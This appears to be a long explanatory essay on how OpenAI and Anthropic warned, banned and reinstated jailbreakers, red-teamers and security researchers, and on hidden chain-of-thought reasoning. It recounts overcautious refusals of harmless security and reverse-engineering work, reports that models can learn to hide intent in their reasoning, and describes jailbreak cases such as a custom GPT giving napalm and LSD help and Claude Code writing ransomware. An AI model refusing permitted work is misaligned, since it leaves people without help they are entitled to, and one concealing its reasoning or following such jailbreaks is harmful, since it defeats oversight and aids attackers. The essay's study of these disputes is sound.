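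The post says OpenAI hoped to read the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. This works only if the text is legible and reflects how the model reaches its answer. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its reasoning polite and within policy, the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as badly as before. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users. Reasoning without this training may contain things OpenAI would not allow in an answer, and the company did not want to show them to the public. In March 2025 OpenAI reported evidence that models can learn to hide their intent when training puts strong pressure on their reasoning.

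This is a strong argument for not training on the reasoning, but a weaker one for hiding it, since OpenAI could show people the text without training on their reactions. The case for secrecy also assumes that customers who read the raw text would complain and push the company to clean it up. That is plausible, because a company will want to stop publishing offensive or alarming text under its own name. Keeping the reasoning out of training has also proved difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) discusses OpenAI's disclosure that the models scoring some of its training runs had access to the chains of thought, though the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

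The commercial reason was "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on work it had paid for. A rival that trained on a collection of o1's successful reasoning on hard problems might get much of the benefit of OpenAI's reinforcement learning for the price of API access. Of the three reasons, this one best explains why OpenAI would not only hide the reasoning but also threaten people who went looking for it. A competitor who collects a million examples might do much more harm than a curious user who sees some untidy reasoning.

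A year later, OpenAI still gave two of these explanations. In the October edition of its *Model Spec*, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it withholds the chain of thought because it may include unaligned content, and "for competitive reasons".

Willison objected as a developer, writing that "interpretability and transparency are everything to me" and calling the hidden reasoning a big step backwards. When a program built on a model gives a wrong answer, its developer needs to find out whether the model misread the prompt, relied on false information or made a mistake at the last step. Developers using o1 paid for the reasoning text, which was the text most likely to show this, but could not see it. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them partly by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from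 the reasoning in its answer. This helps readers who want to understand a correct answer more than developers looking for the cause of a wrong one.

OpenAI's argument for monitoring gives red-teamers a better case than Figueroa's one-sentence plea did. If manipulation is most likely to show up in a model's reasoning, independent testers have the most to learn from reading it. When OpenAI warns them off, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own reading of the text or on a model-written summary. The company's best reply is that it cannot tell Figueroa from a competitor's employee who enters the same prompts. It could have dealt with that by checking his identity. It had also adopted some safe harbor wording for researchers earlier in 2024, but neither article says whether that wording covered him.

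### What happened to the people OpenAI warned

None of the coverage names a warned person who then lost access to o1 or reports that anyone appealed. OpenAI may never have carried out its threat, the recipients may have stopped, or journalists may not have reported what happened later. OpenAI now directs people to an appeal link in the warning email, but the passage that PC Gamer printed in 2024 mentions no way to contest the warning. In 2026, OpenAI sent more warnings to testers over what it called "cyber abuse".

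Some forum users reported losing their accounts after they started using o1, but they described themselves as ordinary customers. One said in the launch thread that OpenAI's staff had lifted a ban apparently related to hunting and predators. Another wrote to the company and learned that it had cleared a mistaken flag.

In the later thread, two developers reported losing their API accounts. One kept resending rejected prompts to o1-mini to find out what was wrong, until OpenAI disabled the account for violating its policies. Support staff answered none of the developer's messages for nearly four days, and their later replies were canned. The other developer had used the API since GPT-3 without any problems, then lost the account shortly after trying the o1 models. That developer later said in the thread that OpenAI had restored the account, but that it "took weeks".

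Several people in these discussions suspected that a filter meant to protect the hidden reasoning was flagging innocent prompts. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a forum member told a frustrated developer that a rejection was probably "valid" if the prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning. OpenAI did not confirm this guess in any of the threads. If it is right, the filter harmed some customers more than it is known to have harmed any of the red-teamers. It also penalised normal troubleshooting, since a developer who resends a rejected prompt with small changes looks much like an attacker trying to get past the filter.

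### Requests for reasoning as a sign of copying

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek might have used o1's answers to help train R1, a practice known as distillation, though OpenAI would find this hard to prove without access to DeepSeek's internal data. Fortune also noted that o1's visible answers proceeded step by step, which might have been enough to help a rival even without the hidden text. If DeepSeek did train on those answers, hiding the reasoning protected OpenAI less than it had hoped, though the full reasoning would presumably have been more useful to DeepSeek.

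By September 2025, customers who used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service could also face penalties for asking about reasoning. Powell (2025), in *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*, asked on a Microsoft support forum why Microsoft was limiting how many of his organisation's requests could go through. Microsoft's notice gave affected customers 24 hours to fix the problem before the company took further action, which could include suspending a whole subscription. Powell had received two kinds of error, one for biosecurity and one for what he called a "chain-of-thought distillation violation". He wrote that his team had not changed its prompts recently and did not know which of them had caused the problem.

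A forum moderator replied on October 8 that Microsoft would restore the service the next day. He passed on advice to remove phrases such as "explain your reasoning" and "think step by step" from the prompts. The second phrase was widely used to get better answers from older models, so a company could easily have had it in its software for years. Willison had described o1 as an extension of that technique. Nothing in Powell's post suggests that he was testing safeguards, and because there were two kinds of violation, the one about reasoning may not have caused the throttling.

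In 2026 OpenAI presented the extraction of reasoning as a matter of national competition. It described its defences in a letter to the House committee on competition with China. The letter was dated February 12, according to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed the same defences with reporters in July. According to Semafor, the company uses machine learning and human reviewers to find users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. In September, US agencies issued an advisory about distillation by six Chinese companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* lists reasoning among the abilities the companies wanted.

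Ordinary research can show the same warning signs. Benchmarks score a model's responses, often thousands of them, and researchers studying whether a model's stated reasons match its real ones have to ask about its reasoning. The number of requests may distinguish a copying campaign from a small study, but not always from a large one. Human reviewers could check who is asking and why, but it is unclear from Semafor's report how often they do so before OpenAI acts. OpenAI's current usage policies at least make the rule clearer by banning the extraction of "protected reasoning".

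OpenAI's filters can still block people who are only writing about hidden reasoning. In 2026 a developer asked GPT-5.6 to check the spelling and grammar of *What Is Reasoning*, a blog post about how models reason and how companies hide that reasoning. The safety filters blocked the request, and the developer used Kimi, a Chinese model, instead.

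## OpenAI's ban and reinstatement of the jailbreaker Pliny

On April 1, 2025, OpenAI banned the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, one of the best-known publishers of jailbreaks. It restored the account by the next day and told Pliny the ban had been a mistake. Midjourney is not known to have done the same for any of the testers it banned.

### Pliny's jailbreaks and the removed GPT

Pliny, who has also gone by "Pliny the Prompter", posts jailbreaks of most leading models on X. Pliny told VentureBeat (2024) that they had started about nine months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4o around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and by 2:29 p.m. Pliny had posted a prompt that removed many of its restrictions. Pliny had already jailbroken versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi. They also ran a Discord community where jailbreakers pooled their work, and did some contract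 red teaming.

Pliny told VentureBeat that no provider had ever imposed a ban, "though I've gotten my fair share of warnings". Pliny also said that AI companies had been in touch about the jailbreaks and were "quite impressed". Pliny did not name the companies that gave the warnings or the praise, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had given either.

In late May 2024, Pliny built a jailbreak into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that users can set up with their own instructions and share on OpenAI's site. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* reports that this "GODMODE GPT" would swear and explain how to make napalm. Reporters at the news site Futurism tried it and got help with making LSD and hotwiring a car. OpenAI removed it within hours. According to BGR, the company told Futurism that it had "taken action due to a violation of our policies".

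That action was against the GPT. Neither outlet reports a ban on its maker, and Pliny still had an account until OpenAI banned him the following April. OpenAI had a stronger reason to remove the GPT than its maker, because the company was hosting a ready-made jailbreak that other people could use, whereas it could not take down the prompts Pliny posted on X.

### The ban and its reversal

The April 1 notice gave two grounds for the ban, "violent activity" and "weapons creation". Pliny sent a direct message to a contact at OpenAI. By the next day the account was working again, and OpenAI said in an email it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. OpenAI did not comment to the press.

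The public therefore has only Pliny's account and the wording of OpenAI's messages. Pseudonymous self-reports are usually weak evidence, but this one is stronger than most because Pliny has used the same public identity for years and would lose standing with other jailbreakers, and with the companies that hire red-teamers, by inventing a ban. The prompts Pliny typed in the days before the ban are unknown.

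The two grounds describe what a jailbreaker's prompts are about better than why they are written. Weapons are an obvious subject for testing a safeguard. Fortune (2023) reported that Alex Albert, who also published jailbreaks, had used them to get ChatGPT to give directions for building weapons. The grounds did not include breaking the rule against getting around safeguards, though Pliny does so openly and often.

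A technical fault at OpenAI that day probably had nothing to do with the ban. OpenAI's *Login Issues* (2025) reports that a surge of new traffic triggered bot protection at the company's login provider from the morning of March 31 until 6 a.m. Pacific time on April 1. The system mistook some real users for bots and kept them out of ChatGPT. These users would have been unable to log in, but they would not have received a notice about violence and weapons.

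### What "incorrectly deactivated" could mean

The simplest explanation is that an automated system flagged the weapons content, and a person at OpenAI then reviewed the account and disagreed. This fits both the grounds and the speed of the reversal. The email adds little support, because OpenAI has used the same wording for other restored accounts and may send it after every successful appeal.

Even if a machine made the decision, the word "incorrectly" does not make clear what the error was. A false positive usually means that a system flagged a permitted use, but jailbreaking ChatGPT to get weapons instructions is not permitted. The classifier may have been right about the content and wrong only about the danger. Or OpenAI may have thought that Pliny deserved another warning instead of a ban.

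OpenAI may instead have decided to tolerate a tester it already knew. It had been aware of Pliny's work since at least the removal of the custom GPT ten months earlier, and had apparently let the jailbreaks continue. Tolerance benefits the company because a jailbreaker who publishes everything shows its engineers each new method for free. But in its one-line admission of error, OpenAI did not tell Pliny whether the next jailbreak would be acceptable, and it gave other testers no rule they could rely on.

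The direct message raises the possibility that Pliny's fame and contacts got the account back. Most people who lose an account don't know anyone at the company, and those who do will naturally think of asking them for help. In the same month, the writer of the newsletter Strange Loop Canon (2025) lost an AI account, along with its saved conversations and projects, and could not get an explanation. The writer considered asking acquaintances at the lab, who had helped before when an API key leaked.

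OpenAI has also reversed a weapons-related ban on a man with no apparent following. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's automated safety system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. Freiberger writes in *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* that OpenAI later lifted the suspension. The man then allegedly used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about his former girlfriend and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to suspend his access again.

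So a user does not need to be famous to win a reversal, and a reversal does not prove that the account holder was harmless. Pliny's contact more likely affected how quickly someone looked at the case than what that person decided. Still, all three explanations could be true. An employee who got a message from a famous jailbreaker, saw that a classifier had mistaken the jailbreaks for weapons work, and thought the company was better off with Pliny on its platform than off it would have sent the same email.

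### Whether published jailbreaks do any good

In the VentureBeat interview, Pliny called public red teaming "a public service" and said of the companies that "in a way we're helping do their job for them". That is true only if the companies learn from the published jailbreaks and repair their models. Yet Pliny also said that none of the jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that little effort was needed to revive one that seemed to have stopped working. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt. If Pliny is right about the patches, each post leaves a usable method in public view, and attackers benefit from it for longer than OpenAI does.

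Pliny also hoped to convince people that guardrails and content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors" and that it would be better to remove them. Some of what the filters blocked was fairly innocent. The GPT-4o jailbreak also let users generate explicit lyrics and get an X-ray interpreted. The public benefits from knowing how easily safeguards fail, particularly when a company advertises them as strong. But Pliny is an awkward ally for a provider because they would rather it removed its safeguards, whereas a conventional red-teamer attacks safeguards so that the company can improve them.

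Professional testers are more worried about publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are from two AI safety organisations, the research programme MATS and the non-profit FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they agree with Pliny that outsiders find flaws the companies need to hear about, and they think a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows of one. But they object to posting a powerful jailbreak openly, because criminals can use it until the company fixes it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

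Research by one of the two authors combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. Both sides can cite this result, because earlier publication gave the researchers their material and an attacker could have used it too.

Reporting privately is often no better for the tester. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but their programmes for jailbreaks involving the most dangerous weapons require participants to sign a confidentiality agreement that bars them from discussing flaws, even after the company has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many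 jailbreakers would rather publish on X.

A ban does little about that. It leaves the posts online and encourages the jailbreaker to come back under another name, which makes them harder for the company to monitor. That is a better defence of the reinstatement than the claim that Pliny had broken no rules.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Pliny's next well-documented clash was with Anthropic, which released Claude Fable 5, a powerful model with unusually strict safeguards, on June 9, 2026. In sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in its place. Soon after the release, Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have got useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and posted several screenshots.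 Pliny also released what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems. The company said a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model. The strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so they still work when the model's own refusals fail. Anthropic also said that some of Pliny's examples had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards.

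If some answers came from another model, the switch to Opus 4.8 may explain it, since a tester could easily mistake the older model's answers for Fable 5's. Anthropic did not give this explanation, and outsiders cannot check its finding without the usage records. Judging whether the published answers were dangerous doesn't require those records, but it does take expertise in each subject.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic abandoned its stricter definition within the month. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated June 30, defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, which include training the model to decline dangerous requests. By that definition, talking Fable 5 out of a refusal is a jailbreak, though perhaps a trivial one. The post sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow but harmful, and universal ones, and classes all those reported so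 far as minor. It does not mention Pliny. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 12, had similarly described the potential jailbreaks disclosed to the company as benign or minor.

Anthropic then proposed a 0-to-4 severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores 0, regardless of other factors. If Anthropic was right about Pliny's examples, any that concerned cybersecurity would presumably score 0. For other jailbreaks, the score rises with how easily an attacker can obtain the method, so a jailbreak posted on X is more severe than the same one reported privately. Anthropic was unconcerned about the system prompts in Pliny's release. It does not try to stop people from extracting them, and it publishes them itself.

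The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, took the opposite view to Anthropic's, writing that the model's guardrails were meant to prevent its use for cyberattacks and that this restriction "was bypassed within days". That is fair if any bypass counts, but misleading if readers take it to mean that Fable 5 would now plan a serious attack for anyone who asked. Anthropic denied that it would, and Pliny's screenshots, as SecurityWeek describes them, do not establish it.

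Anthropic is not known to have taken any action against Pliny's account afterwards. Neither SecurityWeek nor Anthropic's three posts mention any. Anthropic had grounds for a ban, because its usage policy forbids unauthorised jailbreaking and its help page on appeals lists repeated violations as a reason for one. It was also keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which would have helped it find the account. But a ban for jailbreaking would have been hard to reconcile with a public statement that no jailbreak had taken place.

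Pliny could not have used Fable 5 for most of that June anyway. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

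## Warnings and bans for security research in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic warned or cut off people whose security work looked like hacking. OpenAI often cited "cyber abuse" as the reason in its notices. Models had become good at finding software flaws, and both companies had added safeguards against customers who might use that skill for attacks.

At OpenAI, the change came on February 5 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first release the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. That rating requires extra safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules on dangerous capabilities. Goldman's *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was clearly better at coding than rival systems. Coding and hacking skills are closely related, because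 a model that understands a program well enough to repair it can also find the flaw that lets an intruder in. OpenAI gives a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, the higher rating of "Critical". Bradbury's *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (2026) reported that Claude helped researchers break into OpenAI in under 72 hours in September.

Most of the people affected were using an AI model to test something else, such as a client's network, their own app or a television they had bought. A jailbreaker who loses an account has usually broken the rule against getting around safeguards, whereas a penetration tester working with a client's permission has not, and mostly wants to work without the safeguards interfering. If the tester is telling the truth, the flag is a false positive.

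The same classifiers can flag people who study AI models, because research on attacks against models uses much of the same vocabulary. OpenAI flagged a doctoral student in that field for "cyber abuse."

### The silent switch from GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 12 a Codex subscriber noticed that the tool had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging and found that the older GPT-5.2 had produced a response. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the subscriber complained that OpenAI was switching models "silently".

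The rerouting was deliberate and backed up the model's training to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. When OpenAI published its explanation, only the latest test version of the Codex command-line program told users when they were rerouted. OpenAI promised to add the same message to its other Codex software within days.

Users also reported at the time that a bug had led OpenAI to flag some people for cyber abuse by mistake. OpenAI had apparently fixed it, and most of those people did not have to do anything to keep access to the new model. These accounts are second-hand and give no numbers. OpenAI expected its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that is a share of all customers' requests, and security professionals send far more suspicious-looking requests than most customers do.

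The subscriber's log is better evidence than an ordinary complaint because it records the model's name and the time. It proves that the model was switched but not why, and the post does not include the prompts. The subscriber had completed OpenAI's identity check, but it is unclear from the post whether this restored access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

Rerouting requests to another model does less damage than a ban, but it can ruin a test if the researcher isn't told. A researcher measuring how well GPT-5.3-Codex finds vulnerabilities could have recorded GPT-5.2's results as GPT-5.3-Codex's. If the check applies to the whole account, rerouting can also affect work unrelated to security.

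Under OpenAI's plan to move to request-level checks, a penetration tester who sent one alarming request would lose the stronger model for that request alone. OpenAI's reason was that joining its vetting programme would not suit everyone. But an attacker can divide a job into harmless-looking parts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who, after ChatGPT refused their direct requests, asked for coding help one step at a time and tried to assemble malware from the answers. A provider has to look at many requests together to notice this, which may be why OpenAI kept acting against whole accounts.

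### Anthropic's ban of a security professional

By about late January, Anthropic had banned a security professional who blogs as chasepd. The blogger's undated post, *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, was online by March 21 and puts the ban about two months earlier.

Anthropic cut off chasepd's access to Claude's website, desktop program and API without warning. It gave no specific reason, only an automated message that mentioned "violations of our terms of service". It also blocked chasepd's phone number, so they could not use it to open another account, and refunded the subscription but not the unused API credit. Almost two months after chasepd appealed, Anthropic had not made a decision, though in the meantime it had launched an appeals form for security professionals.

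For about a year, chasepd had used Claude to review code, write security documentation and work out how an attacker might get into a system. Claude had sometimes also helped with bug bounties and Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking deliberately vulnerable machines. Because this work had not changed, chasepd did not know why Anthropic had acted that day. A new classifier or one unusual prompt that chasepd had forgotten would explain the timing.

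The post is reasonable evidence that Anthropic banned the account, because chasepd writes under a persistent pseudonym and describes the refund and the message in detail. The evidence that security work caused the ban is weak, because chasepd inferred the cause and the post includes none of the prompts.

Despite the ban, chasepd could still use the same Claude models through OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models. For most programming, they switched to MiniMax and Kimi, models that by their estimate did similar work for about a hundredth of the price.

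By April, Anthropic was blocking some security work one request at a time. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a red-teamer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for git, a program that tracks changes to code. The tool refused this harmless request, suggested an older model and linked to an application for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic approved the red-teamer within days. The approval expressly excluded ransomware, but the red-teamer then got Claude Code to write some.

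The interruptions continued after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. Security leaders wrote in an open letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the model's protections were "so aggressive as to be the source of humor". Unlike a suspension, a refusal leaves the account open, and the user can take the question to another model.

### OpenAI's "cyber abuse" notices in June

The June cases at OpenAI come mainly from its developer forum, where users posted complaints and staff sometimes replied. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, rfrisch, a penetration tester with 12 years' experience, reported two warnings. OpenAI withdrew the first after rfrisch appealed and explained the work. It issued the second on June 14 and upheld it.

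The work included writing proofs of concept, short programs that show a client how an attacker could exploit a flaw. rfrisch said they had permission to test every system involved. They also used Codex to develop red-teaming tools, which they then described in blog posts that attackers could also read. OpenAI may have judged the second piece of work more dangerous than the first, or another reviewer may have judged similar work more strictly. rfrisch received another warning despite a successful appeal, and still did not know what had triggered it.

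Readers cannot check rfrisch's career because the forum did not allow the links to LinkedIn, GitHub and a blog that rfrisch tried to include. A staff member replied asking for a ticket number, but neither confirmed nor disputed the story.

A developer, xiehysh (2026), wrote in *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* that OpenAI had deactivated their Pro account on June 21 and rejected their appeal as final. They said their team had been scanning its own commercial app and servers for vulnerabilities. OpenAI could not have confirmed ownership from the prompts alone, because a scanner sends the same traffic whoever owns the target. A staff member found the support case and followed up there, which supports the claim that the ban and appeal happened but does not show that the team was innocent. The public thread ends before any decision.

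Two undated posts suggest that it could take little to trigger a "cyber abuse" notice. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, sergeykomlev described building a tool that let users and administrators export account records from the company's own product. Codex wrote the code without objection. About a day later OpenAI sent a warning, which it upheld on appeal without naming the prompt or the rule. The classifier may have reacted to the code because a data thief could also use a program that copies account records in bulk.

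The other post, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, is by a cybersecurity recruiter. OpenAI deactivated the recruiter's account and refused any further appeal. The recruiter blamed the résumés from red-team applicants that they had been pasting into ChatGPT. If this guess is right, OpenAI punished someone for the subject of a text, much as it had apparently done in 2024 with users who mentioned o1's reasoning. Neither poster was doing security research, and both explanations come from the people affected.

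### The doctoral student whose account stayed locked

The clearest case involving someone who studies AI models is that of a PhD candidate in language model security. The student's post, *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, is undated, but its support ticket number is slightly lower than those from around June 25, which suggests mid-June.

The student was researching how prompts change a model's behaviour, including ways to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The work also covered "theoretical propagation dynamics". The post does not explain this phrase, but a classifier might well associate it with self-spreading malware. OpenAI flagged the prompts as cyber abuse and deactivated the account, along with its prepaid API credit. Almost immediately, the student received an automated reply saying the decision was final.

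Hours later, the student reached OpenAI's Trust & Safety team. The student said a specialist there read the research logs and understood their academic purpose. OpenAI then wrote, "We have determined that we incorrectly issued a warning on your account." But the account stayed locked, and nobody answered when the student wrote back to say so.

The student blamed a race condition, a fault caused by the timing of two processes, and thought the automated refusal had blocked the specialist's decision from taking effect. A simpler possibility is that OpenAI decides warnings and deactivations separately and had reversed only the warning. Another forum user had the opposite mismatch in July, when OpenAI upheld a "warning" on an account that it had reportedly shut down. People therefore can't rely on OpenAI's messages to learn what it has decided about their access.

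A staff member eventually took up the case and thanked the student for the ticket number, so the complaint was real. In the reply, the staff member neither confirmed nor disputed the quoted email. The thread does not show whether the student recovered more than two years of conversations, which included research data.

### The deactivations of June 24 to 26

OpenAI deactivated a cluster of paid accounts between June 24 and 26, including some belonging to people it had already vetted. *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* was posted by a user who did independent security work and had approval for Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme meant to let such people work without interruption. This user had been using Codex in the same way for weeks or months. Another user in the thread reported having the same approval and also being deactivated.

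A staff member wrote that the team was "actively investigating" the reported bans and would post an update once it understood the root cause. No such update appears in the thread. In *Account Deactivated*, staff confirmed that OpenAI had resolved a known issue that wrongly deactivated some accounts, but this was apparently an earlier fault from the start of June.

Lacking an explanation, users guessed at the cause. One had subscribed through Google Play and blamed a billing error. Another noted that OpenAI had acknowledged on the same days that Codex usage limits were running down too fast, and suspected that a fault in its fraud and abuse detection systems had caused both problems. A third had just reset their usage allowance and wondered whether the extra usage had looked suspicious. *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), by another affected subscriber, lists other possible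 causes, including account records that no longer matched. OpenAI did not confirm any of these theories in the threads.

The notices also differed, which makes a single cause less likely. One user said the stated reason was "Cyber Abuse", and another got a generic policy notice right after upgrading to a Pro plan. Approval for Trusted Access did not protect users from the cyber classifiers if those were responsible, and it was irrelevant if the fault was in billing.

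OpenAI restored at least one account, possibly that of the thread's author. It apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the user's access, the same phrase it had used with Pliny. The user had paid on June 7 and lost access on June 25, but the restored account was on the free plan. Others in the thread had had two appeals rejected, in some cases almost instantly, and asked this user what to write.

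These posts and the staff reply are good evidence that an unusual number of people were losing accounts at the same time and that OpenAI knew about it, though each post is weak evidence of why one person lost access.

### Reverse engineering a television

In July, *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security site, described complaints that ChatGPT and Claude could refuse to analyse how an attacker would exploit a flaw, even when the product's owner had given permission. Bans were in the news again in October, this time over reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to work out how it functions.

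A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made this much easier by letting people point an AI agent at a device and have it extract and read the built-in software. Koebler (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *Reverse Engineer Anything* that owners used the tool to remove advertising from smart televisions and to revive gadgets that the manufacturers had abandoned.

A security researcher who posts on X as log4j used OpenAI's service to study a 2025 Samsung television. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), log4j published the work and two days later, on October 23, announced that OpenAI had deactivated the account for "Cyber Abuse". log4j also lost about $500 in credit. They said they had only reverse engineered their own devices and had never used OpenAI to find vulnerabilities or write exploits.

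A Chinese-speaking user had also reported on October 12 that OpenAI banned their four-year-old account after they tried the same tool with Codex, according to VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026). On October 26, Eric S. Raymond, a well-known open-source programmer, publicly attacked the AI companies' security policies. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and came from "difficult decision boundaries". He said OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

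OpenAI restored log4j's account on November 3, 11 days after the ban. It apologised by email and again said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. This is the best documented of the year's cyber cases, although the prompts are still missing from the record. log4j published a screenshot of the email, an OpenAI employee commented publicly on the type of ban, and news outlets in several countries covered the dispute, including the International Business Times UK (Puri, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*).

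Some coverage made the reversal sound broader than it was. The Chinese outlet 新智元 concluded that OpenAI had officially approved any reverse engineering without malicious purpose. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, attributed a sentence about never having banned reverse engineering to the apology email. But 新智元 itself reported that the email did not mention reverse engineering and that the assurance came from Gogineni on X. An engineer's post is a much weaker promise than a company email, which a customer could cite in a later appeal. If the fix worked, it also took time. On November 2, a week after Gogineni's reply, a developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning for a security review of their own code.

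Publicity may have helped log4j, as a contact at OpenAI may have helped Pliny, but log4j's account still stayed closed for eight days after Gogineni had called such blocks accidental. The ban followed publication, as Midjourney's bans did, but an automated system is a more likely cause at OpenAI because users who had published nothing widely noticed were getting the same notices.

Claude users reported refusals over the same weeks. *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, published by Tom's Hardware, connected them to a new rule that allegedly barred the model from recreating "a specific existing game". The rule seemed to be aimed at a flood of cloned games, but users said Claude was also refusing harmless reverse engineering. 新智元 presented Anthropic as the stricter company. It may have been stricter in its refusals, but VPNLab found that the reported bans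 for reverse engineering involved only OpenAI.

Matt Brown, a penetration tester who uses AI to analyse devices, told 404 Media that all the blocks he had seen on reverse engineering fell under the "cyber" category. He was buying hardware to run models himself because the large companies could change a model's rules without warning. He had already used GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in his propane tank's gas monitor, though few smart television owners have the equipment or skill to do the same.

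A larger number of ChatGPT users lost their accounts from November 7. One subscribed to the $200-a-month Pro plan, belonged to an OpenAI access programme for security work and protected the login with a physical key. OpenAI's support staff gave no reason. The user suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different regions was the cause, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026).

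This case is probably not about security research. 机器之心 found that the complaints came mostly from people who had resold API credit, shared accounts or turned Codex access into a service for others, although some users denied doing any of this. A few days earlier, OpenAI had also begun limiting how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card. VPNLab's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) reported that, as of November 8, OpenAI had not explained the deactivations. A vetted researcher could easily have lost an account for reasons unrelated to their research.

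### Acting before the intent is known

Providers have good evidence that attackers use their products. Cisco Talos, a security group, collected prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running Claude Code, Codex and similar tools. Some attackers had used the models as software engineers and got very sophisticated, clearly malicious code. These logs are more convincing than a provider's own report on misuse because Talos had the attackers' own prompts and, unlike a provider, had no bans to justify.

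A less certain example is the April intrusion into the production systems of the web company Vercel. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he strongly suspected that AI had sped up the intruders, because they moved quickly and understood Vercel well. Skilled people could also have done this without AI.

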